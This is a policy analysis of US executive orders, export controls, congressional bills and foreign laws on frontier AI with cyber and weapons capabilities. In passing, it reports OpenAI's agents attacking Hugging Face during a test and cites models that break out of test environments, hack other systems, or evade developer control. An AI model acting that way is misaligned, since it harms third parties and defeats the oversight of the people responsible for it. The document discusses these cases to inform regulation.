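President Biden issued the first federal rule on dangerous models in October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The imaginary protein-design model, at 10^24 operations, would have exceeded the second threshold, but the exploit-finding model would have fallen below the first.

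President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. NIST had also agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the results were not made public under these agreements, which did not cover every frontier developer.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Commerce Department was to list the most obstructive ones for a new litigation team at the Justice Department, and to attach conditions to federal broadband money for states with certain AI laws. By late April 2026 the administration had missed deadlines under the order, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

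An executive order cannot override a state law, so California's SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress acts. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's order, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks both states' laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge. If courts struck down both laws before Congress passed one of its own, no US law would require frontier developers to assess weapons and cyber risks.

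### How Mythos changed federal policy

The Trump administration opposed rules for AI developers until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers in April 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how the White House and the National Security Council pushed for an agreement with the leading AI companies. The companies cooperated, partly to avoid "more draconian steps". In May, several of them, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

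Officials also considered compulsory vetting. An early draft of an executive order would have required it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Miami Herald cites a Politico report that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing advanced models. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes three camps in the administration. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, the investor David Sacks favoured light regulation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to give the government early access voluntarily.

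The third camp mostly won. The draft that leaked on 22 May was already voluntary, but Trump called off the signing. The order he signed on 2 June mainly shortened the review from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a category called the "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones qualify. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The same section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence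 or approval for releasing a model.

Whether a model qualifies under the order depends on what it can do, while SB 53 goes by how much computation went into it. The exploit-finding model could therefore qualify under the order at 3×10^25 FLOP, though its developer could decline to take part. The protein-design model could not qualify, however dangerous its designs, because the tests cover only cyber capabilities.

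The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers don't take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also gave no role to CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, and the department declined to tell Axios why. Commerce is among the agencies to be consulted, but the NSA makes the final decision on which models are covered.

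### The 18-day export control

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign national access to them. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic responded that night by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, Fortune (2026) reported.

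The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The government had in effect blocked two models for 18 days with a letter to one company. It did not publish the letter, and other developers had no public test for predicting whether they would be next.

The department relied on export control law, which Congress wrote for goods, software and technical know-how. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting someone use a model counts as an export under those rules. The department's use of that law does not contradict the June order, at least on paper, because the order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only the powers in the same section.

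### Secret tests

On 4 August the White House met AI companies to review its voluntary plan for testing models before release. It intended to share the details only with companies that might take part, according to Fortune (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

Some of the secrecy is justified. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But those risks don't explain why the procedure itself has to be secret. Outsiders can't tell how many models the government has tested, or whether a developer has ever delayed a release because of the results. California's rules are weaker in some ways, but the public can read them and compare them with what a developer has published.

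### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the administration announced an accord with AI companies the same day, and that the vice president praised the policy of working with the industry instead of regulating it. In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

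Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, which contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the task force and the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

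The accord is voluntary. As Stan points out, it also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and the auditor would start work about a year before California has to publish its criteria for independent verifiers. Still, the accord calls for developers to hire an auditor, which neither California nor New York requires.

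### What the federal measures rest on

Of the main federal steps since 2023, only two drew on a statute to make developers do something, and neither is still in effect.

| Measure | Legal basis | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule, 2023 to 2025 | Defense Production Act | No |
| NIST's testing agreements | Agreement with two companies | No |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | President's authority over federal agencies | No, its targets are the states |
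| Access agreements, May 2026 | Agreement, under White House pressure | No |
| Pre-release testing, from June 2026 | Executive order; developers take part voluntarily | No |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Export control law, though its reach is disputed | Yes, in effect, for 18 days |
| Accord and auditor deadlines | Companies' promises | No |

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein called their analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call". The title fits the whole period, because a developer that refuses a voluntary test now knows that the Commerce Department may send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, so its cooperation is not entirely voluntary. This pressure can work faster than a statute, and it reached a capability that SB 53's cyber clause only partly covers. But it depends on what the administration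 in power wants, and a company that receives such a letter has few published rules to cite if it thinks the government is wrong.

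## What would the bills before the US Congress change?

Several bills before Congress would give officials a published rule for stopping a dangerous model. Officials had no such rule when they wrote to Anthropic in June. None of the bills is law or close to a vote. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. An older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relies on federal testing, and Anthropic has circulated a milder draft of its own.

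### From disclosure to blocking

Two narrower House bills reflect Congress's earlier priorities. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would require disclosure, but a developer that published the required information could sell its model to anyone, whatever the model could do. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919) lists cyber offence among the capabilities that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands, but it would only have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting such models from theft. It authorises no regulation.

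Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that Mythos's cyber capabilities persuaded her to join him. In June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill came seven weeks after the draft.

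The July bill kept the three-year preemption of state laws, which alienated some safety advocates and Democrats. Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in force, as would the MONITOR and SAFE bills. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### Which weapons and attacks the bills name

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same casualty and damage thresholds. But it adds cyber weapons to the clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covers any help in developing them that is not publicly available. This would close the gap in California's cyber clause, because the July text could apply when a criminal gets ransomware from a model and launches the attack personally, if the damage were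 large enough.

The July text also counts the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as one.

The hypothetical exploit-finding model would still not be covered, because the July threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The protein-design model would be excluded on two grounds, since it took far less computation and its maker did not train it on broad data. Officials would have to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but they could only raise it.

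Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are missing from that list. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) would have the Energy Department study how likely advanced systems are to cause "adverse incidents", which include loss of control and an adversary using a system as a weapon. Its purposes are broader than those of the other bills and include civil liberties and jobs.

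Jacobs argued for the SAFE AI Act by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Several of the bill's most unusual powers are aimed at this kind of harm, which involves no malicious user. CAISI could require companies to keep a set level of human oversight and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

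### Who would test the models

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would instead use private evaluators, called independent verification organisations.

The July FRONTIER text would require a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. These rules would cover a heavily funded start-up with sales of $400 million, even though such a company is too small for most of California's duties. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also face an assessment by a licensed evaluator.

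To get a licence, the evaluator would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its proposed tests to the Commerce Department. The department would have to revoke the licence if the evaluator's methods became obsolete, or if it had failed to point out that a model it approved was inadequately protected. The risk of losing its licence would give the evaluator more reason to look for dangers than if it only had to check paperwork.

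The evaluator would judge whether the company had reduced the risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed it. This test is more permissive than it sounds. A 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, so a developer that forecast $2 billion in benefits could argue that its model passed, even if the people who benefited were not the ones who bore the risk.

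Anthropic's draft would regulate evaluators less strictly. They would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. The companies they assess could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves out private evaluators. As introduced in 2025, it would make participation in testing compulsory and fine a developer at least $1 million for each day it deployed an advanced system without taking part. California's maximum fine, by comparison, is $1 million per violation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Hawley as saying that the administration already does some testing informally and that the bill would "put a little more process around it", which understates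 what the bill would require.

### What it would take to block a model

The bills differ most in who has to prove what.

| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Does it override state AI laws? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Withhold the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Not stronger ones | Introduced by Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders | Not stronger ones | Discussion draft, published 2 December |
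| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block a dangerous model, though no federal safety standard binds developers | Not stronger ones | Revised by Trahan in November |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Forbid deployment if the developer refuses to take part in testing | No | Introduced in 2025; no floor vote |
| Anthropic's draft | Show a court that a catastrophe is imminent | Some of them | Circulated privately; leaked in October |

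Suppose the developer of the exploit-finding model trains a larger version, using 1.2×10^26 operations, and testers find that it can take over a typical hospital network, though nobody has threatened a hospital. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval before releasing the model. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block the release based on the test results.

Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The developer's lawyers could correctly reply that no attack is planned. By the time the police found a plan, customers might have had the model for months. If the developer had published the weights, a court order would come too late to have any effect.

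The word "imminent" does not necessarily have this effect, because the July FRONTIER text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present as soon as a dangerous model is available, long before any particular attack is near.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. That depends partly on whether the courts would uphold another export control letter like the one in June. But the June letter worked without the administration first proving anything to a judge, and a statute with a demanding test would give companies a strong argument against another such letter. Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies". The Next Web reported that the company conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise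 enough" and would be rewritten.

### Models that stay inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal as well as external deployment. Of the published proposals, it deals most directly with a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff. The July FRONTIER text would require less. A company's framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model in-house, and the text's definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and use. The Hawley–Blumenthal ban would apply to releasing a system outside the developer's custody.

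A rule that starts at internal deployment may still start too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which comes before any deployment. After that incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, an original cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Government evaluators working inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, might notice a weak test environment before anything got out of it, while an outside auditor who comes once a year probably wouldn't.

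### Should developers need approval before release?

Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, argues that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. Developers know the most about their own models, so it makes sense for them to supply the proof. Requiring approval in advance also suits harms that can't be undone, such as an epidemic or the release of open weights.

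House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks companies can police themselves, and warns that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. An approval process could act like a moratorium if the regulator were slow. Delay would also reduce safety, because security teams would wait longer for a tool that finds flaws in their own networks. A regulator could limit that harm by letting vetted defenders use a model during the review, an idea already in the June executive order.

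A US licence also can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a similar model. Open-weight models are so close behind on cyber tasks that blocking an American model might give defenders only a few months, which would help mainly if they spent the time fixing software.

The Trump administration's current approach is voluntary on paper, and the MONITOR Act's licence would turn a request into a legal condition. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act as in effect formalising the current approach, which seems to give that approach too much credit.

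#### Delay and cost

Compliance costs are a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties. For a company that has spent $10 billion on AI, a $10 million assessment would add 0.1% to that spending. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller firms. Under those thresholds, however, a small company with a dangerous model may face few duties or none.

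The bills' timetables are a bigger problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the time horizon for cyber tasks would grow about fourteenfold in those 18 months. The July FRONTIER text gave officials 180 days to write the rules and developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. Good tests take time to draft, but until they were ready, the government would have to rely mostly on the emergency power.

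#### Do regulators know enough?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods that do not yet exist. The congressional bills depend on the same kinds of evaluations and audits. A licensed evaluator can't reliably certify that a model is safe from misuse if nobody knows how to measure that safety.

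Still, CAISI and AISI already run useful tests of hacking skill. These tests can reveal a dangerous capability, even if passing them is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Private evaluators would spread the work, but officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad evaluator. The SAFE AI Act's in-house testers would build that expertise within the government, but they would be expensive to recruit because AI companies want the same people.

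#### Companies writing their own standards

Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, wants the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law. A practical reason for this is that AISI's simulated network went from unbeaten to nearly too easy within months, and a numerical limit in a statute would have gone out of date just as quickly.

Twenty organisations and five individuals took the opposite view in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter and signed it alongside Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signatories wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits, examination of models before internal and external deployment, and a federal minimum that states could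 exceed. They called these demands the minimum for a law on frontier AI, and listed chatbot protections for children among the other measures that deserve attention.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these demands. The FRONTIER Act falls short on the first, because each company would choose the risk thresholds in its own framework, subject to federal rules on what a framework must cover. Doubts about this approach come from a centre-right think tank as well as from safety campaigners. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which discusses the bill's June predecessor, questioned whether transparency and accountability are enough to govern frontier risks.

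A regulator could require an outcome without prescribing the method. For example, it might forbid the release of any model that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen, and update the tests for this every few months without going back to Congress.

#### Blocking on weak evidence

Even a fairly good test will block many harmless models if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test blocks 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. On average it would block 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe.

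This is a good reason to treat a failed test as grounds for further investigation. A short, renewable order with a right of appeal would limit the damage from a mistake. Demanding near-certainty would be riskier, because a company can release a wrongly blocked model a month later, but nobody can take back a pathogen. If a model only endangers small, badly defended networks, the harms of wrongly blocking it and wrongly releasing it are closer, so officials should need better evidence to keep it from defenders.

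### Other proposals in Congress

Senate Majority Leader John Thune is negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would require models to be designed with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from Reuters and notes that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed over who should run the tests. Cruz has said the bill is concerned with biological or nuclear threats, a description that leaves out cyberattacks. Unlike the three strongest proposals, the bill would override state AI laws.

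Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy planned a similar measure, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning artificial superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A kill switch could stop a model on its developer's own computers, but it would do little about stolen or published weights, since whoever runs the copy can remove the switch.

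Narrower bills would mainly give the government and companies more information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. In July, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would let AI companies share information about security threats, including foreign rivals' attempts to copy a model by training on its answers. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

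### Will any of them pass?

The AI bills will probably not pass in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to start again. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their text only on 2 December (Targeted News Service) and have not yet introduced it.

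Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the bills get committee time and hearings. Lieu has already suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI to his party's leaders. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so they will need Republican votes too. Of the three strongest bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

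Preempting state laws may be the hardest part of a deal. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who backed the July bill, praised it for replacing differing state rules with uniform standards, which many companies also want. Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. A strict federal law might satisfy both, but Republican leaders have shown little interest in one.

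President Trump could also veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, but Bloomberg reported later that month that he still opposed "any form of robust regulation".

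## What do laws and drafts in other countries cover?

China, South Korea and Japan have national AI rules in force, Brazil has a bill, and the United Kingdom and India have no general AI statute. None of the rules in force expressly requires a developer to find out whether its model could help with a cyberattack or a CBRN weapon, although South Korea's general safety duty could cover both. Frazier's criticism therefore applies more to these countries than to the EU or California. But the UK government runs some of the best public tests of offensive capabilities, even though no law requires them.

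| Country | Main instrument | Does it bind companies? | Where weapons or cyberattacks come in | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI measures (2023) and labelling rules (2025) | Yes | A separate framework that does not bind | Yes, officials can suspend a service |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes | Not named, but a safety duty covers the largest models | Yes, by suspending a service |
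| Japan | AI promotion act (2025) | Barely | A general reference to crime | No |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Government testing, by agreement | No |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Not yet | A ban on autonomous weapons | Yes, if the bill passes |
| India | Governance guidelines (2025) | No | A list of risks | Not under the guidelines |

### China's binding rules are about content

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which seven agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company's internal research. A provider must uphold "core socialist values", take steps to prevent discrimination and make its service more transparent. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Labelling rules that took effect in September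 2025 require visible notices on AI-generated media that could mislead people, as well as hidden marks in the file.

Officials can suspend a service that breaks the measures, whereas California has no such power over its developers. But they usually do so over illegal content. A chatbot that gave out bomb-making instructions might well break the measures, because they prohibit content that promotes terrorism or violence. A working exploit is harder to fit under a ban on harmful content, because defenders use exploits too.

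A Chinese national standard lists 31 risks that providers should check for before launch, in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial offences, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that have to be reliable. The standard is a recommendation, although regulators relied on an earlier version when they decided which services to register. A translator's note in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an English version from a Georgetown University research centre, expresses doubt that the stricter parts can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. The earlier version, from February 2024, told providers to watch for models that could write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for either risk.

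The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 is the Chinese document that deals most directly with offensive capabilities. It comes from the country's most influential AI standards body, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It covers CBRN misuse, the spread of open-source models and "information content risks", a long-standing concern of the Communist Party, and includes a scheme for grading risks. The state newspaper China Daily (2025) reports that the new version adds a principle on preventing loss of control, which Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called a "major leap" in how China thinks about governing AI.

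SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework as a set of guidelines and technical recommendations, so a developer that ignored the parts about pathogens would break no law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an official at China's national computer emergency centre presented the framework as a contribution to international cooperation, so it may be partly intended for an audience abroad. China's Cybersecurity Law is binding and has included an article on AI since January 2026. That article commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no limit on the capabilities a model may have.

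This division between binding rules and advice affects people outside China. Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models in the British and American hacking tests. The Interim Measures protect users in mainland China, so a company that publishes weights for use elsewhere appears to have no duty under them to check whether the model can attack a browser.

### South Korea's safety duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) describes three parts: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader governance. Officials called the legal safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). That is true only if the comparison is limited to countries, because the EU's duties had applied since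 August 2025 and California's law had taken effect three weeks before South Korea's.

"High-impact" AI is a category based on use, much like the EU's high-risk list. It includes hiring, lending, health care and drinking water, so the imaginary hiring tool would qualify. Its operator would need a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of its safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The operator must also "make efforts" to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, a weaker duty than having to complete an assessment. The list also includes nuclear facilities, where the concern is the safe running of reactors, but someone searching AI laws for the word "nuclear" could easily mistake this for a rule on weapons.

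The duty on frontier models applies to models above a compute threshold, which the science ministry's notice for the Act's enforcement decree set at 10^26 FLOP. According to Cooley, operators of such systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the ministry. The Act does not name hacking, weapons or any other danger as part of this duty. A developer that planned carefully for outages and bad medical advice, but not for ransomware, could at least argue that it had complied. The exploit-finding model would fall below the threshold, as it does in California.

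Accounts of the final decree conflict. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry said in December 2025 it would adopt the decree largely as drafted. But *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) records that the signed text left out the draft's provisions on safety and providers' duties. If that is right, the safety duty is still in the Act, but the decree doesn't contain the numerical threshold that triggers it. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises US companies to check before launch whether their tools count as large-scale advanced AI.

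The ministry has stronger powers than fining companies. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum, and the government will not impose any fines before 22 January 2027, according to the trade site AlgeriaTech. In the meantime, the ministry can inspect companies, demand data, order corrections and suspend a service that it judges to be a safety threat. Losing the Korean market would hurt a frontier developer far more than the fine.

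### The UK tests models by agreement

The UK has no frontier AI law, and its government has focused on testing. Its AI minister told Parliament that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The EU has the most detailed law, but its AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety. Unlike AISI, which has to ask for access to a model, the AI Office can demand it.

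AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models in October, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). So its access seems to depend on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps of American officials. That access has been enough to produce the results on "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". The British government has also used frontier models on its own systems, and two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

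*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation. It has no guaranteed access to models before release, developers do not have to tell it about incidents, and nobody has to act if its assessment differs from the company's. If AISI found that a new model could shut down a water plant and the developer thought the risk was acceptable, the developer could still release it.

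The committee listed ten gaps. The UK has no definition of unacceptable risk, no controls on internal deployment, no compulsory incident reports, no power to halt a release and no special safeguards for irreversible releases. Among other measures, the MPs want to give developers a legal duty to prevent harm and to make the misuse of models a crime. They acknowledge that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could still control what those companies sell in the UK, but could do much less about a model that someone downloads from abroad.

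Ministers have so far relied on persuasion. Narayan told developers in October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". A minister in Korea could back up such a request with an order.

#### The clause in the cyber bill

The UK government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). By September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). They chose to act through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

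The UK government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further regulations and a consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece by Smith (2026), is more critical. Smith thinks the clause would give officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, order them to run tests and punish those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

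The two accounts can both be right, because a government can write a broad power for a narrow purpose and settle the details in later regulations. As Smith describes it, the clause would fill several of the gaps on the MPs' list. But whether it covered a developer would depend on who the developer's customers were. It might not cover a model that wrote excellent exploits if no essential service relied on that model, and a bill about cybersecurity would be an odd place to regulate the protein-design model.

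Smith's main objection is that this kind of friction delays British access to tools that defenders need. According to GovAI research cited in the article, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But the UK had no AI statute, so a frontier AI law can't have caused its delays, and the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher.

### Japan and India avoid strict duties

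Japan passed its first general AI law on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. The law's purpose is to encourage AI, and an official outline from Japanese Law Translation opens with the statement that Japan is "lagging behind in AI development and use". The law sets up a headquarters that is chaired by the prime minister and includes every cabinet minister. It encourages voluntary action instead of strict regulation, according to the OECD's *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026).

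Japan's AI law requires companies to cooperate with government policy, but it sets no fines and gives nobody the power to block a model. The government can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance. Article 3, in Japanese Law Translation's English version, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), recognises that improper use of AI could encourage crime, and it names transparency as the remedy. Few provisions anywhere match Frazier's complaint so closely. Japan does have an AI safety institute, but the government founded it in February 2024, more than a year before the law.

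India's IT ministry published non-binding AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They recommend relying on existing laws for now, and they suggest a national database of AI incidents and a role for India's safety institute. The risks they list include bias and deepfakes, but also loss of control and offensive uses such as attacks on critical infrastructure. In February 2026, India made binding rules that require online platforms to label realistic AI-generated media and take down unlawful content faster. India, like China, therefore has compulsory rules on labelling but only guidance on the most dangerous capabilities.

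### Brazil's ban on autonomous weapons

Brazil's bill 2338/2023 lists a weapon among the AI systems it prohibits. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) shows that it went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, on 17 March 2025. Fourteen months later it was still pending there, along with a government bill to create a national system for regulating AI, according to Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026).

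Most of the banned practices resemble those in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that they include subliminal techniques, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and, with some exceptions, live face recognition in public places. The EU has no equivalent of the ban on autonomous weapons, which El Venezolano News' *En qué consiste la ley preventiva sobre la IA* describes as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

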